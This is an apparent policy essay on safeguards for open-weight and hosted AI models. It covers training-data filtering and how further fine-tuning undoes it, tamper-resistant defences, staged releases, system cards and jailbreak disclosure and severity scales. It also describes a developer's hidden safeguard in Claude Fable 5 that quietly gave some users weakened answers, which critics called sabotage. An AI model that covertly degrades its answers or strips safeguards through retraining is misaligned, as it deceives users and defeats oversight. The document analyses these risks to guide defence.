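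The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of related text, more than ten times as much as earlier defences had withstood. Training on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly disabled a rival defence called circuit breaking, but it didn't restore the filtered models' missing knowledge. This matters for honest users, because a company that adapts a model to its own documents could otherwise remove a safeguard by accident.

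Ten thousand steps is still a modest barrier. The retraining took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect good training material to be harder to get than computing power. The harmless dataset and tests they used had cost more than $200,000 to make, and dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. This is plausible, but only one group has to assemble it if that group then shares the dataset or the retrained model.

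Filtering also fails when the user supplies the information. The filtered models answered well when the researchers gave them a relevant scientific abstract, as a search tool might. Circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous topics, helped, but no defence in the study withstood retraining combined with supplied documents.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can find the right paper could also read it without a model, so the model may add little harm. This argument is more convincing when the person is an expert than when they are a novice who can't understand the paper. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of whether large models without expertise use documents less effectively than models with expertise, but this seems likely because human novices use them less effectively than experts.

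This weakness is useful to legitimate researchers. A vaccine scientist can give a filtered model the relevant papers and get help with them, but would get no help from a model that refuses to discuss the subject. Filtering could therefore hinder specialists less than refusals do, as long as the model has still learned enough biology to interpret the papers.

Filtering the training data seems to work for knowledge but not for behaviour. In other experiments, researchers removed toxic language from the data, and the resulting models were not consistently harder to turn toxic. O'Brien and colleagues suspect the reason is that an insult requires no precise facts. Filtering is therefore a poor defence against harassment. O'Brien's team also tried to strengthen its safeguard by training models on false biology, but this had no clear benefit and often raised the models' scores on the threat questions.

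All of these results come from multiple-choice tests of small models that were weaker than others of their size. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets for the much larger gpt-oss, but *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) found that this had no substantial effect. The paper compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model of similar general ability whose data had not been cut in this way, and the two did about equally well on biology. This is only weak evidence against thorough filtering, since a model can still learn a great deal from half of a large dataset. But it does show that developers have to measure whether a cut worked.

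### Evo 2 and the missing viruses

Evo 2 is a genome model that learns patterns in DNA roughly as a language model learns patterns in text. Its developers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes people, other animals and plants, from its training data. This should have made the model less useful for designing dangerous viruses, but it also made the model less useful to virologists with good intentions.

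*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) tested whether further training could undo the exclusion. The researchers further trained the 7-billion-parameter version on the kind of sequences excluded from its original training. They then examined whether its new skill extended to other viral sequences, how well it predicted the effects of mutations, and whether its internal activity contained information about virulence, the severity of the disease a virus causes.

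Casper and colleagues cite this study as evidence that filtering out a niche scientific topic does not produce a durable safeguard, whereas filtering out a whole domain can. One likely reason is that a model can learn much of the same material from related data. Viruses use their hosts' cells to reproduce, so a model trained on the genomes of animals and plants has already learned a lot that applies to the viruses that infect them.

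This is a problem for developers who want to remove only the most dangerous facts and leave the useful science intact. Removing a narrow set of facts hinders honest researchers less than removing a broad one, but it is also easier to reverse. The problem may be worse in cybersecurity, where attacking and defending a system require much of the same knowledge. Casper and colleagues list this as an open question.

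### Testing the version an attacker could make

If outsiders can remove a model's safeguards, a developer should test the model without them before publishing the weights. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI did this for gpt-oss in 2025. They trained private copies to stop refusing, then tried to make them as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and millions of dollars' worth of computing time who could not build such a model from scratch.

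A developer that tests only the unaltered model can wrongly conclude that it is safe. On a set of written questions about biological threats, the model OpenAI planned to publish scored zero because it refused to answer. After the additional training, it scored above the human experts.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions, one of which is whether an attacker could raise gpt-oss to the company's "High" capability threshold. To answer it, Wallace and colleagues compared the altered model with a non-refusing version of o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had already judged to be below the threshold. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests, did worse on the others, and was weaker overall in cybersecurity. It fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even though the researchers had trained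 it specifically for that task.

OpenAI also asked whether publishing gpt-oss would significantly increase what people could do with open models. It compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. On most biology tests, at least one of these already scored at or near the level of the unaltered gpt-oss. The altered version generally scored highest, but by small margins. In separate tests with the nonprofit SecureBio, it scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's model with web browsing. OpenAI's internal safety advisers concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the High threshold even after the alterations, and the company published it.

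The second comparison probably underestimated what an attacker could already do with the rival models, because the researchers didn't retrain them as they did gpt-oss. The real increase in risk may therefore have been even smaller than the scores suggest.

The first comparison could be too optimistic, because no test can rule out a better way to alter the model. OpenAI's team had excellent tools for 2025, but people will still be able to get the weights in 2028, when the tools may be better. A developer should therefore leave a wide margin below its threshold. The conclusion also depends on OpenAI having rated o3 correctly.

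Few developers seem to have followed this example. In 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such tests before release. Part of the reason is cost, since a small company can't imitate an attacker with a budget of millions. It could still run a cheaper version and publish the limits of what it tried, which would tell outsiders more than a refusal rate.

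Tse and colleagues recommend setting a lower capability threshold for open weights than for hosted models, since the developer can't add filters or close accounts later. They sort models into three zones. In the green zone, the developer can publish the weights because the risk is broadly acceptable even if people remove the safeguards. In the yellow zone, the developer should restrict or stage the release, and in the red zone, the developer should suspend it. Developers should also repeat the affected tests after a material change, such as new training data or new tools for the model to use.

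This is the right principle, but the framework leaves the size of the reduction to overall judgement, so two developers could follow it and reach opposite decisions about similar models. It also recommends lighter checks for models well below the closed frontier, which could become too lenient as the frontier advances. Open models follow closed ones within months, and an open model well behind the best hosted system can still do serious damage because it lacks that system's filters.

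### Training safeguards to resist alteration

Some researchers try to embed safeguards so deeply that removing them would take nearly as much work as training a new model. Their methods include circuit breaking, unlearning (training a finished model to lose particular knowledge), and simulating attacks during training so the model learns to withstand them.

So far these safeguards don't last long. Casper and colleagues report that inventors of new defences often say they survive thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. When other researchers attack the same defences, the best hold for only several hundred training steps, and many fail within dozens. A developer should therefore not rely much on a claim of resistance until independent researchers have tried to break the defence.

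The likely explanation is that these methods mostly hide knowledge. The model stops using the information, but it remains in the weights, and a little further training can make it accessible again. Tse and colleagues cite research in which even a very small amount of unrelated training undid the effects of leading unlearning methods. Removing the information more thoroughly may not be enough either, as the title of *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) indicates. Even if a model has no information about a subject, further training may teach it quickly.

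Casper and colleagues found that defences that survive repeated retraining also tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Honest users therefore get a weaker model every time they use it, while a determined attacker has to remove the safeguard only once.

Most experiments have studied only retraining, but other changes, such as compression, can also weaken safeguards. People routinely compress large models to fit them on cheaper hardware, so a small business could weaken a model's safeguards without knowing it. Developers could prevent some of these accidents by testing and publishing compressed versions themselves.

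Özcan and colleagues describe built-in safeguards as "early-stage and technically demanding", which still seems accurate. Safeguards are worth including if they don't make the model noticeably worse, because they protect people who alter a model carelessly and discourage some amateurs. But Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of steps of retraining may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. A developer deciding whether to publish the weights should assume that someone will remove the safeguards.

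### Publishing less of the model, or publishing it later

A developer can reduce the danger by publishing a smaller version, as Meta did with its OPT models. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous ability more in larger models. Attackers therefore have less to gain from a smaller version. It is also cheaper to run, which helps poorly funded laboratories, but they can't use it to study behaviour that appears only in the largest models.

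Another option is to host the model first and publish the weights later. Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3 in 2026. Vetted security partners tested the model, then the company opened wider access and an API, and it published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Casper and colleagues suggest that one of the steps could be a hosted fine-tuning service. Developers would normally want to let users of this service train on whatever they liked, to see what people would try with the published weights.

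Such a trial will mostly reveal careless and impatient users. If a developer has announced when it will release the weights, a sensible attacker will wait and then use them in private. The trial is still useful for finding accidental harms and testing demand, but an absence of visible attacks is weak evidence that none will follow.

Developers could also publish only some parts of a model. In split deployment, for example, some of the model's layers run on the user's computer and the rest on the developer's server. The user gets some local control, and the developer can still cut off access. But the two parts have to communicate for every piece of text the model produces, which slows the model down. Attackers may also be able to reconstruct the hidden part from its behaviour, especially if that part is small. Researchers don't yet know how much of a large model a developer would have to hold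 back to prevent this.

A newer approach concentrates a dangerous ability in a separate module during training, so the developer can leave it out and publish the rest of the model. This would be close to ideal for dual-use subjects, because vetted scientists could receive the complete model and everyone else could download a version that lacks only that ability. Tse and colleagues note that researchers have demonstrated the approach only at small scale.

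Technical locks are even less ready for large models. A developer could make a model run only on approved hardware, but users would need that specialised hardware. The developer could also publish the model in encrypted form and keep control of the step that prepares users' requests. Existing systems that use this encrypted approach can handle models with tens of millions of parameters, while the largest open models have trillions. Either lock would prevent users from running the model independently, so they would lose much of what makes open weights valuable.

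### Hosts, platforms and app developers

Once the weights are public, other organisations can take some of the protective measures that the developer no longer can. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which followed a workshop with GitHub in April 2024, traces a model from the company that trains it to the people who use it. Each organisation along the way has different means of preventing harm. The table's middle column summarises the document's example of sexual images made without the subject's consent, and the last column gives a weakness of each measure.

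| Organisation | What it can do | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider, which trains and publishes the model | Screen the training data and supply a content filter | Others can retrain the model or drop the filter |
| Model adapter, which fine-tunes it for a purpose | Keep the filter or add a better one | Some adapters set out to remove safeguards |
| Hosting service, which stores or runs models | Remove models designed to make such images | It may have too many models to check |
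| App developer, which builds a product on the model | Detect the images and let users report them | The app may exist to make them |
| Social media platform | Limit the spread of the images | The images already exist |

Partnership on AI distinguishes deliberate misuse from recklessness, which includes harm caused by badly informed people. The chain should work much better against recklessness than against deliberate misuse. An app developer who wants a safe product will use a free tool such as Llama Guard, Meta's downloadable safety classifier. A developer who wants to sell fake nudes will ignore it, so it is up to hosting services and social media platforms to stop that developer.

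Some hosting services run models for customers on their own computers, so they can monitor use and close accounts much as the original developer could. These services become more important as open models get larger. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly seven times as many as the Llama model that needed $200,000 of processors. Few individuals can run it at home, so most users will depend on a hosting service. Checks by these services could stop many amateurs from misusing the model, but a well-funded group can still rent machines and run it themselves, or choose the least careful host.

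Some platforms host models for people to download. They can refuse an upload or remove a model, but they can't see how people use the downloaded copies. They also have trouble finding models that break their rules. Casper and colleagues note that testing thousands of models is expensive, particularly if each test involves retraining. Researchers have developed ways to infer a model's ancestry from its weights, which could help platforms find altered copies of models they have banned. However, an uploader can defeat these methods with some effort.

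Strict rules on one site may also push harmful models to another. When Civitai banned deepfakes, for example, thousands of models reportedly moved to Hugging Face. Platforms would have more effect if they shared lists of banned models. But sharing lists would also make a wrongful ban more damaging, so researchers would need a way to appeal.

The weakest point is that nobody clearly has to act when a model is modified in harmful ways. Tse and colleagues treat responsibility for these modifications as an unsettled question. European rules partly answer it. A company that significantly changes a general-purpose model can itself become the "provider" and take on the duties that follow, but this won't reach someone who uploads an altered model anonymously.

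### Kimi K3.1 Pro, Ergo and Mistral Large 4

Moonshot combined two of these measures when it launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026. It first offered the model through its own apps and API, and promised on its Kimi blog to release the weights by 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November that the weights were available on Hugging Face. A hosted stage of less than two weeks can reveal obvious faults, but it leaves little time to study misuse.

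The other measure was to remove material about cyberattacks from the training data. According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, Moonshot wanted to avoid extending what freely available models could do. It compared several models on its own test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous version | 33.3% |
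| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

By this measure Moonshot achieved its aim, because the cuts lowered K3.1 Pro's score from above that of DeepSeek's open model to below it. But the released model still solved about nine tenths as many hacking tasks as the uncut version, and more than twice as many as K3. On these tasks, K3.1 Pro would offer little to an attacker who already had DeepSeek's model, but it would be a large improvement for one who had been using K3.

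The cuts may also be easy to reverse. K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more training, so the cuts presumably affected only the later training and couldn't remove anything K3 had already learned. The 81% applies to the model as Moonshot released it. To estimate the lasting benefit, someone would have to retrain the model on the missing material and test it again, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, called Moonshot's account unusually frank for a model launch but warned that it was a launch post, not a technical report. The published score of the uncut version was especially useful, because readers can judge a safeguard only if they know how the model performs without it. Moonshot could improve the account by reporting how much the cuts reduced the model's usefulness to defenders, who need many of the same skills.

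Amazon (2026) released Ergo with fully open weights on 1 December, under Amazon's own licence. The company promoted the control this gives customers, who can run the model on their own hardware and customise it with their own data.

Amazon's announcement also compares Ergo with K3.1 Pro and the French open-weight model Mistral Large 4. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming by agents, Amazon measured 63.3% for K3.1 Pro, 46.2% for Ergo and 30.1% for Mistral Large 4. If models that program better also hack better, a stripped version of K3.1 Pro would be the most dangerous of the three, and Moonshot had the most reason to make cuts. But these scores don't measure the safeguards in Ergo or Mistral Large 4, or what either model could do after an attacker retrained it. Customers who plan to build on either model should ask for tests of altered versions as well as benchmark scores.

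## What should be said about a model, to whom and when?

What a developer publishes about a model can prevent or cause harm by affecting what people do with it. A warning about a model that finds software flaws may lead a bank to repair its network, but it may also show criminals that such models are worth having. Dinan and colleagues wanted developers to treat safety less as the absence of risk and more as the ability of users, developers and technology together to anticipate new threats. People can't prepare for a threat they haven't been told about. Developers should generally tell users about any limit that affects their work, while details that would help an attacker should go first to whoever can repair the weakness.

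### From model cards to system cards

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, proposed a standard document of one or two pages, called a model card, that explains what a model is for, what data its developers used and how well it works for different groups of people. One example covered a program that detects smiles in photographs. When it labelled someone as smiling, it was wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. A single accuracy figure would have hidden this problem, but a company could learn of it from the card in a few minutes and decide against using the program.

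Developers of the largest models now publish system cards, which also cover safeguards and dangerous abilities. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is 319 pages long. Its many tests include ones for honesty, behaviour as an agent, skill at writing software, and help with biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic had already published a 244-page card for Mythos Preview. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, this was Anthropic's first card for a model it didn't offer commercially. Publishing it made sense because people who couldn't use the model might still have to defend themselves against a similar one.

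Different readers need different facts, and one document can't serve them all well.

| Reader | What they need to know | Where Anthropic puts it |
|---|---|---|
| Person using the app | Whether another model answered, and why | A notice in the conversation |
| Business building on the API | Why a request failed | A reason returned with the refusal |
| Outside researcher | How each test worked and which version it covered | The system card |
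| Policymaker | The overall risk from all the company's models | A separate Risk Report |
| Tester who has broken a safeguard | Where to report it and whether they may publish | A reporting programme |

A longer document gives specialists more to check, but it can leave everyone else less well informed. At two minutes a page, the Fable 5 card would take more than ten hours to read, so most people will rely on the two-page summary or a news article. They are then unlikely to learn of a limit that the summary omits, even though the company can truthfully say it disclosed it. Long documents are also more likely to contradict themselves. For 16 days, the summary of the Fable 5 card gave the risk from the model's own misaligned behaviour as "low", while the detailed section gave it as "very low". This error was harmless, but it might not have been if the summary had given the lower rating.

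Developers can reduce the problem by putting on the first page any fact that would change a reader's decision, and repeating it in the product when it applies.

### The hidden safeguard in Fable 5

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, a paragraph in the model's card described a safeguard that restricted "frontier LLM development", the work of building the most advanced large language models. Examples included designing AI chips and writing the software that spreads training over many machines. According to the original wording, which Willison (2026) reproduced before Anthropic replaced it, the safeguard would "not be visible to the user".

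Requests about cybersecurity or biology were openly passed to Claude Opus 4.8. Fable would itself answer requests about AI development, but less well. Anthropic listed three possible methods: altering the prompt, steering the model's internal activity as it wrote, and adding a small amount of extra training. A user could therefore get a deliberately weakened answer without knowing it. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

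The safety argument for the restriction was that Anthropic could otherwise speed up other developers, who might build equally dangerous models with weaker safeguards. Its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but Anthropic expected the worst offenders to ignore them.

Anthropic also had a practical reason for the secrecy. In a statement that Willison quoted, it explained that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and that takes time. If users see a notice after every block, a rival can keep rewording a request until the notice disappears, so the developer has to block a wide band of similar requests, including harmless ones. A rival that can't tell when the safeguard has acted can only guess whether a rewording worked, so a narrower safeguard may be enough. Anthropic could therefore release Fable sooner and with very few false positives.

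Secretly weakening a model's answers works only if users can't easily check them. A hacker can run an exploit and see whether it works, so a weakened one wouldn't fool them for long. But an engineer building a training system might spend weeks of expensive computing time before discovering that the advice was poor. Secrecy is therefore most effective where an honest user caught by mistake would lose the most. That user also can't report the mistake, so the developer doesn't get the complaints it needs to correct the safeguard. And since nobody can tell whether a request fell within the 0.03%, all AI researchers have a reason to distrust any disappointing answer.

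Critics objected within hours, and Goldman (2026) quoted several of them in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI safety is hype to justify monopolies. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would still use its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, so the frontier would keep advancing and power would become more concentrated.

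In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert asked why Anthropic hadn't used a visible classifier, as it had for other subjects. He considered a model misaligned by definition if it becomes less intelligent without telling the user. He also worried that a company could next let its model silently manipulate a workplace if the company judged that workplace's use of AI unsafe.

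Howard's objection applies equally to a visible restriction, so it is about who should have the best models. The objection to secrecy is harder to answer, and people who accepted the restriction shared it. Mowshowitz, for example, thought Anthropic had legitimate reasons to keep others from using Fable to build frontier models, but called the initial approach a serious mistake.

Anthropic reversed its decision the day after the release. It apologised, saying it had "made the wrong tradeoff", and promised that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. On 11 June it corrected the system card and noted the change at the front. It kept the restriction itself, partly for national security reasons. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, quoted a spokesperson who said the safeguards stopped adversaries from using Claude to catch up with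 the United States in AI chips and the software that runs them.

Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. The increase seems to have been modest, since by September *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* listed frontier AI development among the categories with the lowest false positive rates. Anthropic gave no figure, but the listing suggests that it could make a visible safeguard fairly precise in a few months.

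Lambert welcomed the change but wrote that it did not fully repair the broken trust. Critics could object, though, only because Anthropic had disclosed the safeguard in the card. After seeing this criticism, another company might decide to disclose less, which would be much worse. A better policy is to tell users that a safeguard exists, what subject it covers and when it has acted, and to keep private only the details of how it detects a request.

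### Announcing a dangerous ability

Anthropic was much more open about the dangers of Mythos Preview. When it announced the model on 7 April 2026, it gave access only to its partners in Project Glasswing but described the model's hacking skills publicly. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. In a test on Firefox flaws, it produced 181 working exploits, while the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had produced two in several hundred attempts. Anthropic engineers with no security training had asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete exploit by morning.

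The same day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the largest banks to a meeting to make sure they were taking precautions, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). The Bank of Canada met the country's major banks three days later, and the Bank of England planned similar talks. Anthropic had also discussed the model with US officials before the announcement, so private briefings alone might have prompted the US meeting.

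A public warning makes more difference to defenders whom nobody would think to brief privately. In its May update, Anthropic reported that Glasswing had spurred many other organisations to check their own code with publicly available models. In the three weeks since Anthropic's scanning product launched, customers had used Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic was describing the success of its own project and product, and companies would have fixed some of those flaws anyway. Still, a warning is supposed to prompt this kind of preparation, which didn't require access to Mythos Preview.

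One argument against such announcements is that they also inform attackers. A criminal group that doubted that AI could write exploits learned in April that it could, and that other developers would probably have similar models within months. But well-funded groups were likely to find this out for themselves, while a small hospital was not, so the warning probably helped defenders more.

The other argument is that calling a model dangerous helps to sell it. Fortune's *Anti-AI sentiment is rising and it's starting to turn violent* (2026) accepted that fear of Mythos might be justified but described fear as "pretty effective marketing". Anthropic also had a financial reason to look impressive, since it filed confidentially for a stock market listing about two months later. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quoted a sceptic who complained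 that outsiders couldn't evaluate the model and that it was unclear how much human help it had received.

Some outsiders could evaluate Claude Mythos Preview. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The most useful check for the public came in June, when Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) compiled the available evidence and reached different conclusions about the model's ability to find flaws and its ability to exploit them.

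Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks into one index to measure exploitation. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had argued that the two models were equally good. Epoch AI found that the disagreement arose because some testers had used an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview and because several of the tests were too easy to show a difference between the models.

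The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing's partners also received large credits for using the model, so some of the rise could be due to more searching. When the model examined curl, a data-transfer tool that other AI scanners had already checked, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. Epoch AI concluded that the Mythos models' abilities were not just "hype". It thought the model's main advantages in finding flaws were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws were serious.

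Anthropic had claimed that Mythos was a leap in both finding and exploiting software flaws. Its warning was well founded about exploitation but possibly overstated about discovery. If older models can already find most flaws, a company that waits for access to Mythos is losing time it could spend scanning its code with those models.

Exaggeration is also hard to correct once a warning has spread. The podcaster Rob Wiblin published an explainer video a few days after the announcement, and later, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, he described himself as "50/50" on the question. Developers should therefore arrange for an independent tester to publish results on the day they announce a model, when most people form their opinion.

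### What to withhold, and from whom

Anthropic would have been reckless to publish every flaw the model had found, even though doing so could have settled the dispute sooner. Carlini and colleagues reported that more than 99% of the flaws still had no patch. They therefore described many of them only in general terms, and acknowledged that this made some of their claims hard to verify.

As a partial remedy, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash for several of the secret documents. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file. Nobody can work backwards from it to the file, but changing even one letter of the file produces a different hash. When Anthropic releases a document, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the company had the same text in April. Anthropic promised to release the documents within 135 days of reporting each flaw. For a flaw reported on the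 day of the announcement, the deadline was 20 August.

This prevents a company from inventing its evidence afterwards. It doesn't show that the flaw is serious or that the chosen examples are typical, so it can't replace an outside test.

Carlini and colleagues published their search method, which was simple. They gave the model a program in an isolated environment and asked it to find a vulnerability. Separate copies of the model worked on different files, starting with those most likely to contain flaws, and a final copy checked whether each reported vulnerability was real and important. Attackers can use the same method with other models, but publishing it was reasonable because Anthropic had already used it in earlier work and thousands of defenders needed to learn it.

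The software industry already has a convention for disclosing individual flaws. The finder tells the maintainer privately and publishes the details after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. The deadline puts pressure on companies that would otherwise ignore the report, and the delay after a patch gives users time to install it.

AI makes the 90-day deadline for publishing software flaws harder to meet. Anthropic reported in May that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers had asked the company to slow its reporting. At that rate, a volunteer fixing flaws one at a time would finish about six in 90 days. If the volunteer received 20 reports at once, about 14 flaws would become public without a patch. Extending the deadline would avoid this, but other people with similar models may find the same flaws in the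 meantime. When a project is overloaded, the finder should report the most dangerous flaws first and include a tested patch where possible.

Companies should also share different information about safeguards with different audiences. After Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic published a detailed list of the harms its cybersecurity classifiers were and were not designed to prevent. Programmers need this to plan their work. Attackers can read it too, but knowing where the boundary is meant to be is much less useful to them than knowing how to cross it.

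Governments get more information than the public does. Anthropic promised to notify US officials of significant jailbreaks, let them test new safeguards and show them its reports on attackers before publication. Officials can act on these sensitive details, but the public then has to trust both the company and the government. Readers also have to trust a company when it removes passages from a public safety report. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists the scope of redactions among the recent changes to its policy. An outside reviewer who has read the full text should state publicly whether the missing parts would change a reader's conclusion.

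### Hearing from users and testers

User feedback is the easiest way to find mistakes. Anthropic asks people to use a "Send feedback" option when Fable wrongly blocks their work, and uses the reports to narrow its safeguards. But these reports show only wrongful blocks, not the dangerous answers that get through.

Developers can pay people to find those failures. Anthropic's bug bounty, which rewards people who report jailbreaks, has had hundreds of participants. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes the company's goal of having an automated system find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants together. The company compared its system with bounties on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September 2026, and announced in October that it had met the goal.

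An automated system can test a model after every update, which would be an improvement. But Anthropic designed the system, ran the comparison and controls what happens to the results. Independent testers are still valuable because they can look for problems the company hasn't considered and can tell the public if the company doesn't fix them.

Usage terms seldom fully exempt good-faith testers, so Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed two protections in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). In a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue people who test its models in good faith and follow its rules for reporting problems. In a technical safe harbour, it also promises not to close their accounts for that work. Testers need both, since a promise not to sue is little help to someone who loses access halfway through a study. Because criminals may pretend to be researchers,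 protection should depend on how people behave, such as whether they report problems promptly and avoid harming anyone.

Companies have adopted these ideas unevenly. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* praises Anthropic's programme for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anyone can submit a finding without signing a confidentiality agreement, publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other companies whose models have the same weakness. But Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports, and the programme doesn't cover jailbreaks for biological or chemical weapons. Most other laboratories exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes entirely. A tester who finds a technique that works on five companies' models may therefore have only one safe place to report it.

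### A scale for jailbreaks

Once a report arrives, the developer has to decide how urgent it is. When Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards in June, Anthropic and the US government had no shared way to describe how serious this was. Anthropic then proposed a four-criteria scale, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
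|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do the same | Significantly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | Works for a narrow task | Works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Needs skill and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Needs specialist knowledge to find | Already widely available online |

The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) framework has five grades, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), according to ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards* (2026). For the most severe cases, such as a jailbreak that attackers are using to cripple a power grid, Anthropic promised to start deploying countermeasures as soon as it had confirmed the severity.

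Capability gain measures added harm, so the score for the same behaviour changes over time. SecurityBrief UK describes Anthropic's example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbroken model that found the flaw before its public disclosure would have given attackers a major advantage, but one that finds it today gives them nothing new because ordinary scanners can find it too. Each score therefore needs a date and a list of the tools the assessor used for comparison.

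Amazon's technique would have scored low on capability gain, since weaker models did the same in Anthropic's tests. A published scale might have helped both sides see this sooner. But Anthropic was testing its own product and benefits from a low score. When a government may act on the score, a public body or an independent laboratory should confirm it.

A very high score for capability gain should be enough to rate a jailbreak as serious, whatever its other three scores. Suppose a jailbreak takes an expert team a month to find and works for only one task, but that task is shutting down a power station. It would score low on breadth, ease and discoverability, so averaging the four scores would make it look minor, even though a well-funded group could spend a month finding it.

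Other developers may soon use something similar. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a system that rates jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, compared it to CVSS, the scoring system that security teams have long used to decide which software flaws to fix first.

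## Who can hold back or withdraw a model, and how?

The developer of a hosted model can restrict or withdraw it within hours, and a government may be able to order it to do so. In June 2026, the US government issued such an order over a reported jailbreak, and all users of Anthropic's newest public model lost access for almost three weeks. A narrower response was probably possible, but nobody had decided in advance what should trigger it or who would check the evidence.

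### From a narrower feature to a full shutdown

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes five groups of measures that a developer can take, separately or together, when a model turns out to be dangerous after release.

| Correction | Examples | What harmless users lose |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | Block certain people, or serve only an approved list | Little if the block is accurate; everything if they are not on the approved list |
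| Limit frequency | Cap the number of prompts per hour | Speed, mostly for heavy users |
| Restrict features | Filter answers, switch off fine-tuning, limit how far the model can act alone | The affected feature |
| Restrict uses | Ban high-stakes applications, stop the model from using other software | Some kinds of work |
| Shut down | Take the model off the market, cut the power, delete it | Everything |

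These corrections work only while the developer controls access, so they can't reach weights that people have already downloaded.

O'Brien, Ee and Williams want developers to decide in advance what would trigger restricting or withdrawing a model. In one of their examples, the trigger is evidence that somebody has used a model to design a dangerous new pathogen. The developer calls an emergency meeting and limits the model to customers whose work is critical to safety. Everyone else goes back to the previous model until the developer has fixed the problem.

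Limiting a model to approved customers isn't always safe, however. In another of their scenarios, attackers use a leaked model to break through a hosted model's filters faster than its developer can fix them. The developer considers keeping the hosted model available to approved customers, but shuts it down completely because the attackers could hack into those customers' accounts.

A plan also has to name who can act on it. Toyota let any worker stop the production line by pulling a cord, and Amazon gave its customer support staff similar authority to withdraw a defective product. A developer could similarly let a safety engineer restrict a feature, but leave a full shutdown to senior managers. O'Brien, Ee and Williams suggest automatic triggers for very fast failures.

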